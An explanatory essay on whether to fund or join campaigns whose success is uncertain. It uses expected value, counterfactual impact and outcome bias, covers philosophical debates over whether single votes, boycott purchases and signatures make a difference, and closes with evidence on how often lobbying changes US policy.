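# Acting when success is uncertain: the case for campaigns without guaranteed impact

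## What does it mean to act without knowing whether the action will work?

Acting under uncertainty means choosing before anyone can know what will result. A charity that pays for a campaign to change a law, or a government that builds a flood barrier, spends the money first and learns later, if at all, whether it made a difference. Most of the terms for discussing such choices come from decision theory, the study of how to choose well given one's beliefs and wants. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, has brought these terms into charity and campaigning.

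A person who campaigns for a new law is uncertain about three separate things: whether the law will pass, whether the campaign will be what makes it pass, and whether the law will do any good. These doubts are easy to confuse. For example, people may decide not to campaign because they think the law will never pass or because they think it will pass anyway, which are opposite beliefs about its chances. If a law already has a 95% chance of passing, a campaign can add at most 5 percentage points. If the chance is only 5%, a campaign that could raise it to 15% may be well worth the effort. These probabilities don't indicate whether the law would do any good.

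### Probability and expected value

A legislature votes on a particular bill once, so a "30% chance" of passing is more naturally read as a degree of belief. It cannot mean that the bill passes in 30 out of 100 identical votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out the classic definition of degree of belief, from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which uses betting prices. A person believes to degree 0.3 that the bill will pass if 30 cents is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket worth $1 if it passes and nothing if it fails. The definition doesn't cover people who refuse to name a price or who find a whole range of prices acceptable.

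A person's degrees of belief have to be consistent with one another. Suppose someone prices a ticket that pays a dollar if a bill passes at 30 cents, and a ticket that pays a dollar if it fails at 60 cents. They would sell both for 90 cents and then owe a dollar whatever happened. But consistency is a weak test, since a person can be consistent and wildly wrong. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a stronger test, in which a person's confidence that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome should match the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. For a campaign, the corresponding figure is the base rate, meaning how often efforts of the same kind have succeeded.

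The expected value of an action is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

*Expected value*, an introduction by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a rescue effort with a 10% chance of saving 100 people. Its expected value is 10 lives, the same as that of an effort with a 20% chance of saving 50. Harms count as negative values. In an example from the EA Forum's *Expected value* entry, one drug works in 60% of cases and then gives an extra year of healthy life. Another works in 40% of cases and gives two years, but the patient loses half a year when it fails. The second drug's best result is twice as good, but its expected value is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 years, compared with 0.6 years for the first.

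One reason to choose by expected value is that luck evens out over many choices, so a person who always takes the option with the highest expected value should end up with the most value. That is a good argument for an insurer but a weaker one for somebody who will run a single campaign. A second reason, which does not depend on repetition, is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains. It applies to people whose preferences meet four conditions: they can compare any two options; their rankings never form a circle; no outcome is so bad that they would refuse even the smallest chance of it in exchange for some gain; and when two gambles share a part, that part does not affect which one they prefer. Such people choose as if maximising expected utility, where utility measures how much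 they care about each outcome.

Utility doesn't always rise in proportion to money. 80,000 Hours points out that a second $10 billion does less for a donor's causes than the first, because good uses for the money start to run out. So anyone who adds up public benefit in dollars is assuming that each dollar of benefit counts as much as the last.

### Counterfactual impact

Comparing options by expected value requires an estimate of each option's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens with an action and what would have happened without it. This can be much smaller than the visible result. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* describes a fundraiser who brings in £1,000 for a charity. Total giving stays at a roughly constant share of national income each year, so most of that money would probably have gone to another charity.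 The fundraiser does good only if the chosen charity uses money better than the charity that would otherwise have received it, and a fundraiser for an ineffective charity may do harm while appearing to help.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the action. Even afterwards, as the EA Forum's *Counterfactual reasoning* entry notes, people often remain unsure about this, and their methods of guessing matter a great deal. Rethink Priorities' *Measuring Counterfactual Impact in Effective Giving* (2026) compares estimates from 22 organisations that encourage donations to effective charities. Among those with roughly similar donor surveys, about 60% of the apparent difference in their counterfactual figures came from method rather than from the donors.

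Campaigns usually involve several groups, which complicates measuring each group's impact. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* describes a case in which $1 million reaches effective charities only because one person and two organisations all play their part. Each has a counterfactual impact of $1 million, since the money would not arrive without them, but the three together also have an impact of $1 million. These figures are consistent because the individual ones measure what would be lost if one member had not acted, while the joint one measures what would be lost if none had. A funder who adds up the claims of every member of a coalition will therefore count the same result several times.

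### A campaign with fixed numbers

Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the public and has a 30% chance of passing if nobody campaigns for it. A foundation can spend $2 million on a campaign, or spend the same money on something certain to produce $2 million of public benefit. There is a 40% chance that this kind of campaign works, raising the law's chance of passing by 10 percentage points, and a 60% chance that it does nothing.

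The average rise is (0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × 0) = 4 percentage points, which takes the law's chance of passing from 30% to 34%. The expected gain is 4% of $100 million, or $4 million. The money would have achieved $2 million elsewhere, so the net gain is $2 million.

A 4-point rise in the chance of victory is a net figure that could arise in different ways. A campaign might turn defeat into victory 6% of the time and, by provoking opponents, turn victory into defeat 2% of the time. If the campaign never backfires, it must be decisive 4% of the time, meaning that the outcome would have been different without it, and make no difference the other 96%.

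| What happens to the law | Probability | Benefit if the foundation campaigns | Benefit if it takes the sure option | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes with or without the campaign | 30% | $100 million | $102 million | −$2 million |
| Passes only because of the campaign | 4% | $100 million | $2 million | +$98 million |
| Fails with or without the campaign | 66% | $0 | $2 million | −$2 million |

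Weighting the last column by the probabilities gives (0.04 × 98) − (0.96 × 2) = 2, the same $2 million as before. The foundation would do better with the sure option in 96 cases out of 100, but the total gain in the other four is larger than the total loss in those 96.

If the law passes, the foundation cannot tell from the vote whether its campaign was decisive. The law passes after the campaign 34% of the time, which includes the 4% of the time when the campaign is decisive. The campaign therefore decides about 12% of the victories, and in the other 88% the law would have passed anyway.

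### Known odds and deep uncertainty

Real campaigners do not have such numbers. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past records, as insurers do. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group. Many cases fall in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit. The mountaineer may have good weather statistics for the region but must still judge how reliable they are and whether they apply to that day.

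Policy analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" for some problems of this kind. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a page from the American research organisation RAND, defines it as a situation in which experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the possible outcomes. Campaigns for new laws can meet all of these conditions. Two experienced lobbyists may disagree about what moves legislators, and so about whether 40% is a sensible figure. The law's supporters and opponents will not agree that it is worth $100 million.

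Knight thought his distinction between risk and uncertainty mattered less than it seems for a person facing one isolated choice. In his account, such a person converts an opinion into something like "so many successes in so many trials" and then treats it like any other probability. This is a fair description of how people behave, but it doesn't establish whether they should trust the figure.

### Judging the decision and judging the result

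The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that a decision "is therefore a bet", and that its quality depends on the stakes and the odds at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote this and explain that only a clairvoyant could use the outcome to improve the decision. If the foundation pays for the campaign and the law fails, the calculation that supported the campaign is no better or worse than it was before the vote.

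People find this hard to keep to. Baron and Hershey gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that a bypass operation would relieve. The operation would also raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, the average rating was 0.70 points higher after a success.

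The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they did not, so a later experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which has an expected value of $240. On a scale from 30 to −30, participants rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Hindsight also affected ratings of the safe choice. Taking the sure $200 scored 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

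Baron and Hershey had only twenty students, and each saw both versions of every case. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a replication of the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The gap was larger, with ratings averaging 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes should not count, yet their ratings showed the bias. Most participants in the replication, by contrast, thought that outcomes should count, but the 44 who said otherwise still gave higher ratings after success.

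Results can sometimes help people judge a decision, and Baron and Hershey allow two such uses. A judge who does not know what the decision-maker knew may reasonably treat a disaster as a sign of carelessness, and a run of similar decisions can teach people what the odds are. Neither use means that a single lost vote proves a campaign was foolish. If a foundation's board judges by results anyway, it will see the law fail 66% of the time after backing the campaign, and its staff will have reason to prefer projects that cannot embarrass them.

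### The case for acting, and three replies

The simplest case for acting starts from the premise that every option, even a cautious one, has an uncertain outcome. An action is worth taking when its expected gain exceeds what the same resources would achieve elsewhere, even if it will almost certainly change nothing. By this reasoning, the foundation should campaign, because the campaign's expected value is $4 million and the alternative's is $2 million. Advocates of this reasoning usually add limits. 80,000 Hours, for example, does not endorse using harmful means to reach a good expected result. It also often prefers rules of thumb to explicit estimates, because an estimate that omits important factors can be far too optimistic.

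One reply is that the foundation should wait for evidence. Its only doubt about its method is the 40% figure, and a pilot study might resolve that doubt before the foundation spends the $2 million, if the vote can wait.

A person can also choose something surer. Knight assumed that people want a larger expected reward before they will make a sacrifice for an uncertain benefit. 80,000 Hours argues that a 50% chance of saving 100 lives is better than saving 10 for certain, and few would disagree. But that gamble has five times the expected value of the certain option, while the campaign has only twice the expected value of its certain alternative and succeeds one time in twenty-five. A person could accept the first bet and decline the second out of ordinary risk aversion.

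The third reply is to refuse to put numbers on the uncertainty. In *The General Theory of Employment*, John Maynard Keynes (1937) saw no scientific basis for calculating the probability of matters such as a European war: "We simply do not know." In *Radical Uncertainty*, Kay and King (2020) extend the point to most decisions that people and governments face, where often nobody can even list the possible outcomes. In a summary of the book, they warn that attaching a probability to every future event leads to false precision.

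All three economists accept that people must decide anyway, and Keynes observed that they behave as if they had done the calculation. A foundation that refuses to put a number on the campaign's chance of success still makes a choice, because declining the campaign means picking the sure option. But without a number, it can be less confident that it chose correctly. If the campaign has a 40% chance of working, it beats the sure option by $2 million. At 20% the two are equal, and at 15% the campaign loses by $500,000. A foundation that can say only that the chance is between 15% and 40% cannot yet tell from the calculation which option is better.

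## Can an act that will almost certainly change nothing be worth doing?

The foundation's $2 million campaign has a 1 in 25 chance of deciding whether the law passes. Most people who take part in politics have far less influence. A voter in a national election may have one chance in many millions of changing the result, and someone who signs a petition or stops buying a product usually doesn't know their chance. If an act will almost certainly change nothing, it is hard to see what reason anyone has to do it. Philosophers call this the inefficacy problem. Voting is the easiest case to analyse, because everyone knows the rule that turns votes into a result.

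### What a vote is worth

Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, imagines an election between two candidates, Daisy and Donald. A voter who cares only about the public good thinks Daisy is better and is deciding whether to vote or stay at home. Let B be the total benefit to the public of electing Daisy instead of Donald, and let d be the chance that this one vote is decisive, meaning here that it breaks a tie or creates one. If a coin toss settles ties, a vote that breaks a tie raises Daisy's chance of winning from one half to certainty, and a vote that creates a tie raises it from zero to one half. In both cases the vote adds half of B, so:

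expected benefit of voting = ½ × B × d

The total benefit grows with the number of citizens, N, so Barnett writes it as b × N, where b is the average benefit per citizen. Voting is then worth its cost, c, if the average benefit is more than twice that cost (b > 2c) and the chance of a decisive vote is at least one divided by the number of citizens (d ≥ 1/N). If d is at least 1/N, then N × d is at least 1, and:

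½ × b × N × d ≥ ½ × b > c

The expected public benefit of a vote does not depend on the size of the electorate. A vote in a country of 80 million may be only a tenth as likely to be decisive as a vote in a country of 8 million, but ten times as many people live with the result. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) had already made this point in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, and they showed that the argument works only for people who care about others. In their example, each candidate expects between 47% and 53% of the vote. With a million voters, someone who would personally gain $10,000 from the right result gets less than 10 cents of expected benefit by voting. But if the better candidate is worth $10 to every citizen, and a third of citizens vote, one vote gives the public an expected $250, whatever the country's size.

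The stakes of an election can be high enough to make voting worthwhile. Barnett notes that the US government collects about $10,000 in tax per citizen each year. If one candidate would spend that money 5% more efficiently, the difference is worth $500 per citizen, far more than voting costs most people. The stakes are low when the candidates have similar policies, or when one group's gains cancel another's losses.

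A voter may also be wrong about which candidate is better. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), complains that people often switch from "your vote makes no difference" to this separate objection. The doubt would be just as serious if a single vote were certain to decide the election.

### How likely is a decisive vote?

The philosopher Toby Ord has a short proof that the chance d can't be much lower than the required 1/N unless the result is a foregone conclusion. The statistician Andrew Gelman discusses the proof in *A new argument for estimating the probability*. It assumes only that the forecast of the vote has a single peak, so that results never become more likely as they get further from the most likely one.

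Suppose that n other people vote and n is even, so that one more vote is decisive only if the others tie. The forecast's peak cannot lie on both sides of a tie. On the side without the peak, results become more likely, or at least no less likely, as they approach the tie. The tie is therefore at least as likely as any single result on that side. There are n/2 such results, and their combined probability is at least p, the underdog's chance of winning. Their average probability is at least p ÷ (n/2), and the tie must be at least as likely as the average:

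d ≥ 2p/n

Suppose that a country has 1,000,000 citizens who all vote, that the underdog has a 20% chance of winning, and that electing the better candidate is worth $500 per citizen. The chance that one vote is decisive is at least 1 in 2.5 million. The total at stake is $500 million, so the expected benefit of one vote is at least ½ × $500 million ÷ 2.5 million, or $100. This is a good return on an hour's effort, even though the vote will almost certainly change nothing.

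In this example Ord's bound is below 1/N, but voting is still worthwhile because the stakes are far more than twice the cost. Barnett gets a higher figure by assuming that if the leading candidate fails to win a majority, there is at least an even chance that they finish within ten percentage points of their opponent. From 2010 to 2018, the candidate who led the polls lost twelve US Senate races, eleven of them by under ten points. The assumption puts at least half of the underdog's probability on the N/20 results in which the favourite gets between 45% and 50% of the vote. That gives d ≥ 10p/N, which meets the 1/N condition whenever the underdog has at least a 10% chance. In the example, it raises the chance of a decisive vote to 1 in 500,000 and the expected benefit to $500.

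### Why one well-known estimate is so small

The philosopher Jason Brennan reached a very different answer in *The Ethics of Voting* (2011). In his example, a candidate's victory is worth $33 billion, 122,293,322 people vote, and each has a 50.5% chance of choosing that candidate. The expected value of one vote is then $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰.

This figure comes from treating each voter as a separate toss of the same slightly biased coin. Over 122 million tosses, chance variations almost entirely cancel out, so the result will be extremely close to 50.5% and a tie is practically impossible. But the calculation assumes that somebody knows the coin's exact bias before the election, and forecasters don't, because a poll can be off by a point or two for the whole country.

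Barnett tests the model by calculating how likely the other candidate, who is only one point behind, is to win or tie. Under the model, this is about as likely as winning a million-to-one lottery 442 times in a row. If each voter instead has exactly a 50% chance of choosing either candidate, a single vote is worth more than $1 million under the same model. With a chance of 1/N, the vote in Brennan's example is worth about $135.

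Elections are sometimes decided by one vote. In 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria depended on Nunawading Province, where the vote was tied. Edlin and colleagues note that more than 500 elections to the US Congress over a century were each decided by fewer than 1,000 votes. For presidential elections, they think 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million is a reasonable range for the chance that one vote decides the result. Gelman, Nate Silver and Edlin later used polls and past results to estimate that an average voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election.

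A single vote can still matter even if, as sceptics reply, a recount or a court would settle any result that close. Some number of votes must make the difference between a recount and no recount, or alter the odds of winning one. In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), Chappell gives this objection as an example of the common mistake of believing that a system responds to large changes but never to any of the small changes that make them up.

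### Safe seats and two-level elections

Ord's bound is proportional to the underdog's chance of winning, so it gives people little reason to vote in places where one party always wins. Before the 2020 presidential election, *The Economist* gave Joe Biden well over a 99% chance of winning New Jersey. In the discussion under *A new argument for estimating the probability*, Gelman says the chance of a tie in California's presidential vote is far below one in 20 million, even though no more than about 20 million Californians were likely to vote.

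Many countries also elect governments in two stages. To change who governs, a vote must decide its own district, and that district must decide the national result. Suppose that the million citizens of the earlier example live in 100 equal districts. In one district the local underdog has a 25% chance of winning. If that district ties, the national underdog has a 10% chance of winning most of the others. Applying the bound at both stages gives:

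(2 × 0.25 ÷ 10,000) × (2 × 0.10 ÷ 100) = 1 in 10 million

The guaranteed expected benefit falls from $100 to $25. If the local underdog's chance is only 0.1%, it falls to 10 cents. The national figure must be the chance given a tie in the district, which can be much lower than the ordinary forecast. If California, which votes heavily for Democrats, were tied in a presidential election, the Republican would almost certainly be winning easily elsewhere, and California's result would not matter. The case for voting is therefore strong in close contests and marginal districts, but it may fail in safe ones.

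### Does the argument extend to boycotts?

Shops and legislatures don't publish the number of customers or signatures that would change their behaviour. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argues that people can often do the calculation without knowing that number. Kagan is defending consequentialism, the view that only the results of acts make them right or wrong. The example is buying a chicken from a factory farm, and Kagan assumes that the bird suffers more than the buyer enjoys the meal.

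Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25 and orders another crate after every 25 sales. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 causes the farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know the running total has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 birds to suffer, so the expected harm is one bird's suffering. This is true for any crate size T, because (1/T) × T = 1.

Kagan then corrects a flaw in this story. The customer who makes the 50th purchase appears to trigger an order, but if the shop sells 67 chickens that day, the next customer would have triggered it instead. Each purchase adds a crate to the order only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. A customer who has no idea of the total has a 1/25 chance of buying on such a day, so the expected harm is the same as before. By the same reasoning, a person who joins a boycott can expect to spare one bird for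 each chicken not bought.

The argument depends on the customer not knowing how many other people will buy chickens. Kagan imagines a customer who is given proof that exactly 66 others will buy chickens that day. This customer knows that a 67th purchase will harm no bird. Kagan accepts that the expected harm is then zero, but treats such knowledge as a rare exception.

### Buffers

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people are often in something close to that position. Budolfson's example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month. He has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000, and a neighbour burns the rest for heat. If he sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next, so the 18,001st sale would add 5,000 shirts. A customer who knows how the business works should still expect a purchase to add almost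 nothing, because sales will almost certainly stay well below 18,000, even though each sale might seem to add one shirt on average.

Suppose that monthly sales roughly follow a bell curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500. The chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt is then about 1 in 80 billion. Multiplying that chance by 5,000 shirts gives an expected effect of less than a ten-millionth of a shirt. Brennan's tiny figure for elections came from the same mathematics. It was wrong there because nobody can forecast an election that precisely, but Richard's sales are that predictable.

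Budolfson thinks real supply chains have the same feature. Supermarkets and wholesalers always have some meat that goes out of date and becomes pet food or animal feed, and at every stage this slack can absorb one customer's decision. The buffers can be smaller than Richard's as long as they are reliable. Even a change in demand that gets past them may have little effect. Cattle ranchers who lease grazing land tend to raise as many animals as their permits allow, and others respond to bad prices by feeding their herds less, so a tiny change in the price of beef may barely change the number of cattle.

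Budolfson's comparison with electricity is weaker. Budolfson says that when one household turns off its lights, the change is lost to rounding when the power company adds up its meter readings. Rounding hides most small changes but enlarges a few. If a company rounds to the nearest thousand units, a saving of one unit has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lowering the rounded total by 1,000, so the expected change is still one unit. Slack reduces the expected effect only if it reliably keeps the total away from a threshold, as it does in Richard's business.

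In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden accepts that buyers in Richard's position would make almost no expected difference, but doubts that many real consumers are in that position. Buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them, and crossing a threshold may have a larger effect when they are further apart. To know that a purchase is harmless, a person would have to know roughly where the thresholds are and how much everyone else will buy. Hedden thinks not even industry experts know this about the world's chicken supply. Effects can also appear later, since a rancher who keeps the same number of cattle this year may have less money to invest next year.

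A boycott can also make sense when its expected effect is smaller than the average effect. Hedden points out that if a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating 100 chickens, buying one is wrong even if the purchase adds only about 0.01 of a bird to production. Campaigners who think the harm is large can therefore accept much of what Budolfson says about buffers and still support a boycott.

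In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, Chappell replies that customers can be sure a threshold is far away only if everyone else keeps behaving as before, and social movements exist to change how people behave. Even slight doubt about the forecast greatly changes the expected effect of a purchase. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new fashion has made every sales figure between 10,000 and 20,000 equally likely for Richard's shirts. The chance of landing exactly on the threshold becomes about 1 in a million, and the expected effect of buying one shirt becomes 0.005 shirts. That is about 80,000 times the earlier figure, though still far below one shirt.

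The disagreement is partly factual, and neither side has measured how production across a whole industry responds to consumers. Hedden is right that a buffer alone proves little, but businesses often keep spare stock to avoid reacting to ordinary changes in demand. Hedden concedes that the appeal to expected value could fail if demand tends to stay away from the thresholds for such reasons, but sees little sign of this in farming, where many producers act independently.

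A boycott can also fail because somebody else does what the boycotter refuses to do. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, calls this pre-emption and illustrates it with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George is offered a job developing chemical weapons and knows that another scientist will take it if he refuses. Refusing would change nothing, even though the work itself would have a large effect. Similarly, if a government caps total emissions and lets firms trade permits, a person who uses less energy may only free up permits for a firm to use. Venkatesh doubts that this makes personal cuts in emissions completely useless, because some emissions need no permit, but thinks that a cut of one tonne probably lowers the total by less than a tonne. Pre-emption concerns counterfactual impact and would arise even without thresholds.

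### Acts that seem too small to matter

The philosopher Julia Nefsky objects that in some cases a single contribution has no chance of making a difference. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Ten thousand men in a desert are suffering from thirst, and ten thousand other people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart. The men will share the water equally. If everyone gives a pint, the suffering ends, but one pint gives each man only an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop. It is hard to believe that any of the men would feel the difference.

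Kagan argues that such cases cannot exist as described. Imagine a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each of which raises the current too little for the victim to notice. With no switches on, the victim says "no" when asked whether they are in pain. If each step felt exactly the same as the one before, the victim would have to give the same answer at every step, including the last. But with all 1,000 switches on, the victim is in agony, so at least one switch must have made a noticeable difference.

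Nefsky replies that this repeats the ancient sorites paradox. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something that isn't a heap, yet removing enough grains does. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution, so Nefsky thinks Kagan cannot simply assume one. Hedden avoids the puzzle by asking how much pain the victim is in, instead of whether the victim is "in pain". If each state were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first. Since it isn't, at least one switch must increase the pain, even if the victim can't tell which. Likewise, at least one pint must reduce the suffering in the desert, and a donor who doesn't know which pint has some chance of giving it.

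An act's chance of making a difference can be too small to justify much. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky considers a single pleasure drive. If its emissions push the atmosphere past some harmful threshold, another driver would almost certainly have done the same a fraction of a second later. That delay might alter the weather, but it is as likely to prevent a storm as to cause one. The drive makes things worse only if global emissions peak exactly at a threshold, which Nefsky thinks is possible but extremely unlikely.

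Nefsky then argues that expected value gives the wrong answer however large or small the chance is. In her example, Ms. Lavish heats an indoor pool, flies often and drives an SUV for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment and drives her old car only on rare hiking trips. One of Ms. Green's trips could produce the same emissions and enjoyment as one of Ms. Lavish's pleasure drives. If the expected harm is too small to make Ms. Lavish's drive wrong, her way of life escapes criticism. If it is large enough, Ms. Green's rare trip is wrong too, which seems too strict.

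This is an objection to using expected value as a complete account of duty. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that a tiny chance can give somebody a reason to act, since both women may have a reason to drive less without either being a wrongdoer. Nefsky adds, however, that the inefficacy problem applies to activism too. A government may respond to a very large petition or protest, but it is hard to believe that one signature or one marcher would change its decision.

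### Can an act help without making a difference?

Many people who join a march would say they want to take part, or to show what they believe. Nefsky argues that these reasons are not enough on their own. Someone who wonders why they should add a pint of water to a relief cart won't learn much from being told to "do their part", because a pint that achieves nothing doesn't seem to be part of the relief effort. If the aim is only to express concern, the donor could keep the water and hold up a supportive banner instead.

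Her own proposal is that an act can help even if it does not make a difference. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, separates contributions that make progress towards a goal from those that are superfluous. In the desert, a pint of water can make progress even though too few people may give and the men may still go short. Once the cart holds all the water they can use, another pint would be superfluous. On this view, a person can have a reason to sign a petition that still needs signatures without believing that their own signature might decide the matter.

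Nefsky's account fits the way campaigners talk, but it faces two difficulties. In *What is the point of helping?*, the philosopher James Fanciullo argues that the account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that even if people do have a reason to act when they seem unable to make a difference, it can't be the one Nefsky gives. The account also has to explain how strong a reason to help is. A volunteer with one free evening and three petitions to promote needs to compare them, and knowing that work on any of them would help doesn't rank them.

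A related idea is to credit each person with a share of the group's result. This does give a number, but the number can be badly wrong. Kagan describes five people who together save 25 lives when four would have been enough. If they share the credit equally, each has saved five lives. Staying with the group would then seem better than leaving to save one other person who will otherwise die, although leaving would raise the total saved from 25 to 26. In *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015), Chappell raises a similar doubt about voting. Every vote for the winner may help to cause the victory, but it isn't clear why an unneeded contribution should matter morally.

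### Choosing for people who think alike

Barnett, Kagan and their critics all ask what a person's act would cause, which is the approach of causal decision theory. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, recommends the act that gives the best evidence of a good outcome, whether or not the act causes it. The two theories can recommend different acts when people make similar choices for similar reasons, and *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* uses this difference to defend voting even in safe states.

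The paper begins with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two people who cannot communicate must each choose whether to betray the other. Betrayal brings an extra $1,000 whatever the other person does, but each gets $1 million if both stay silent and only $1,000 if both betray. Causal decision theory recommends betrayal. Evidential decision theory recommends silence if the two players are even slightly alike, because one player's silence is then evidence that the other will stay silent too. The break-even point is a 50.05% chance that they choose alike.

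Voters also resemble one another. Suppose one person's decision to vote is evidence that turnout will be 0.01 percentage points higher among 200,000 people with similar views, which amounts to 20 extra expected votes. If each is about as likely to matter as the person's own, the value of voting in the earlier example rises from $100 to about $2,100. In a safe state, where the person's own vote has almost no chance of changing the result, the 20 other votes might be in a marginal state.

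*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* considers several objections. One is that polls may already have told a voter most of what there is to know about everyone else, so one more decision adds little. The paper replies that polls can also reveal how closely a voter resembles other people. Another objection is that whatever brings out Daisy's supporters may bring out Donald's too, but the paper argues that the two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly. It also accepts the strange consequence that someone who has always voted for the loser might have to vote for the worse candidate, because that would be evidence that the better one will win.

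The conclusion depends on an unresolved dispute in decision theory. A causal theorist will say that staying at home would not reduce anyone else's turnout, so the 20 votes are good news but the voter didn't cause them. Even for those who accept the evidential theory, the size of the effect is unknown. The paper gives evidence that similar people vote alike, but it doesn't estimate how far one person's decision should change a forecast, and the figure of 0.01 points above is invented. This argument isn't needed to justify a campaign that persuades 20 people to vote, because the campaign causes those votes.

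### Which campaigns resemble elections?

The voting argument applies best to cases like a vote in a legislature, where a known number of supporters changes the outcome and nobody can be sure whether the total will reach it. Suppose the foundation's law, which has a 30% chance of passing, goes before a chamber of 101 members, one of whom will vote against it unless persuaded otherwise. If the forecast for the other 100 has a single peak, the chance that they split evenly is at least 2 × 0.3 ÷ 100, or 0.6%. Persuading that one member therefore raises the law's chance of passing by at least 0.6 percentage points, which is worth at least $600,000 if the law is worth $100 million. The bound can fail if party leaders tell their members how to vote, because the forecast may then have two peaks, one for a large victory and one for a large defeat, with very little chance of a close result.

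Some petitions work in a similar way. Suppose the legislature must debate any proposal with 100,000 signatures, and that a debate would raise the law's chance of passing by one percentage point, an increase worth $1 million. If organisers think every total between 80,000 and 120,000 is equally likely, one signature has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of securing the debate and is worth about $25. If they expect between 10,000 and 20,000 signatures, or the petition already has 150,000, another signature is worth almost nothing as a way to get a debate.

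A protest rarely has an official threshold, but one more marcher can make a difference without one. If politicians pay slightly more attention to each larger crowd, every marcher adds a little. If they notice only the newspapers' estimate to the nearest thousand, each marcher has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding a thousand to it. One marcher achieves nothing if a thousand extra marchers achieve nothing, and the effect of a thousand has to be measured.

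Consumer boycotts of mass-market goods most closely resemble Budolfson's supply chains. Sales are large and steady, sellers keep spare stock, and other buyers may take what the boycotters leave. A boycott of a small local firm is different because the owner may notice losing a few customers. A campaign to make a supermarket chain drop a supplier is also different, because one decision by the chain can move more orders than any buffer can absorb.

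Organisers also have to consider the total effect of everyone they can recruit. In *when is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), Chappell argues that the best reasons for thinking an individual's effort futile, such as buffers, usually apply equally to the group. In a normal month, Richard's shirts would need about 3,000 extra buyers to reach the threshold. A campaign that can recruit only 500 is almost as futile as a single purchase, and it would be misleading to tell recruits that every little helps. If the campaign can recruit 4,000, it would cause Richard to print 5,000 more shirts, even though the result would have been the same without any one recruit.

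## How often do campaigns change outcomes, and can success be foreseen?

The foundation's calculation depends on two guesses: that the law has a 30% chance of passing without a campaign, and that a campaign has a 40% chance of raising that chance by 10 percentage points. Records of how often policies change provide a base rate for the first guess but are little help with the second, because a law that passes after a campaign might have passed anyway. To learn what a campaign adds, researchers have to compare people or places it reached with similar ones it didn't.

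### How often policy changes

Most research on lobbying used to focus on famous fights or bills that came to a vote, so it missed the many efforts that failed unnoticed. For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) instead drew organisations at random from official lobbying reports in Washington, giving the busiest ones a greater chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to what a government health programme pays social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

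After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues, had changed modestly on 13 and had changed significantly on 17. After four years the figures were 58, 13 and 27. Change was uncommon but usually large when it came. One new rule, for example, cut the sulphur allowed in petrol by 90%. Lobbying also tended to last, and on 62 issues it began before the researchers' first two years of study and continued afterwards.

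A wider count gives a much lower rate. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, tracked 538 energy policies that members of the US Congress put into bills in 2007 and 2008. Kang followed each policy from bill to bill because a policy could fail in one and pass in another. A tax credit for solar power, for example, failed in an energy bill and then passed as part of the bank rescue package. Only 45 of the 538 policies (8.4%) became law, and about 72% never reached the floor of either chamber. Kang's list includes proposals that no committee seriously considered, whereas every issue in the study by Baumgartner and colleagues had at least one lobbyist working on it.

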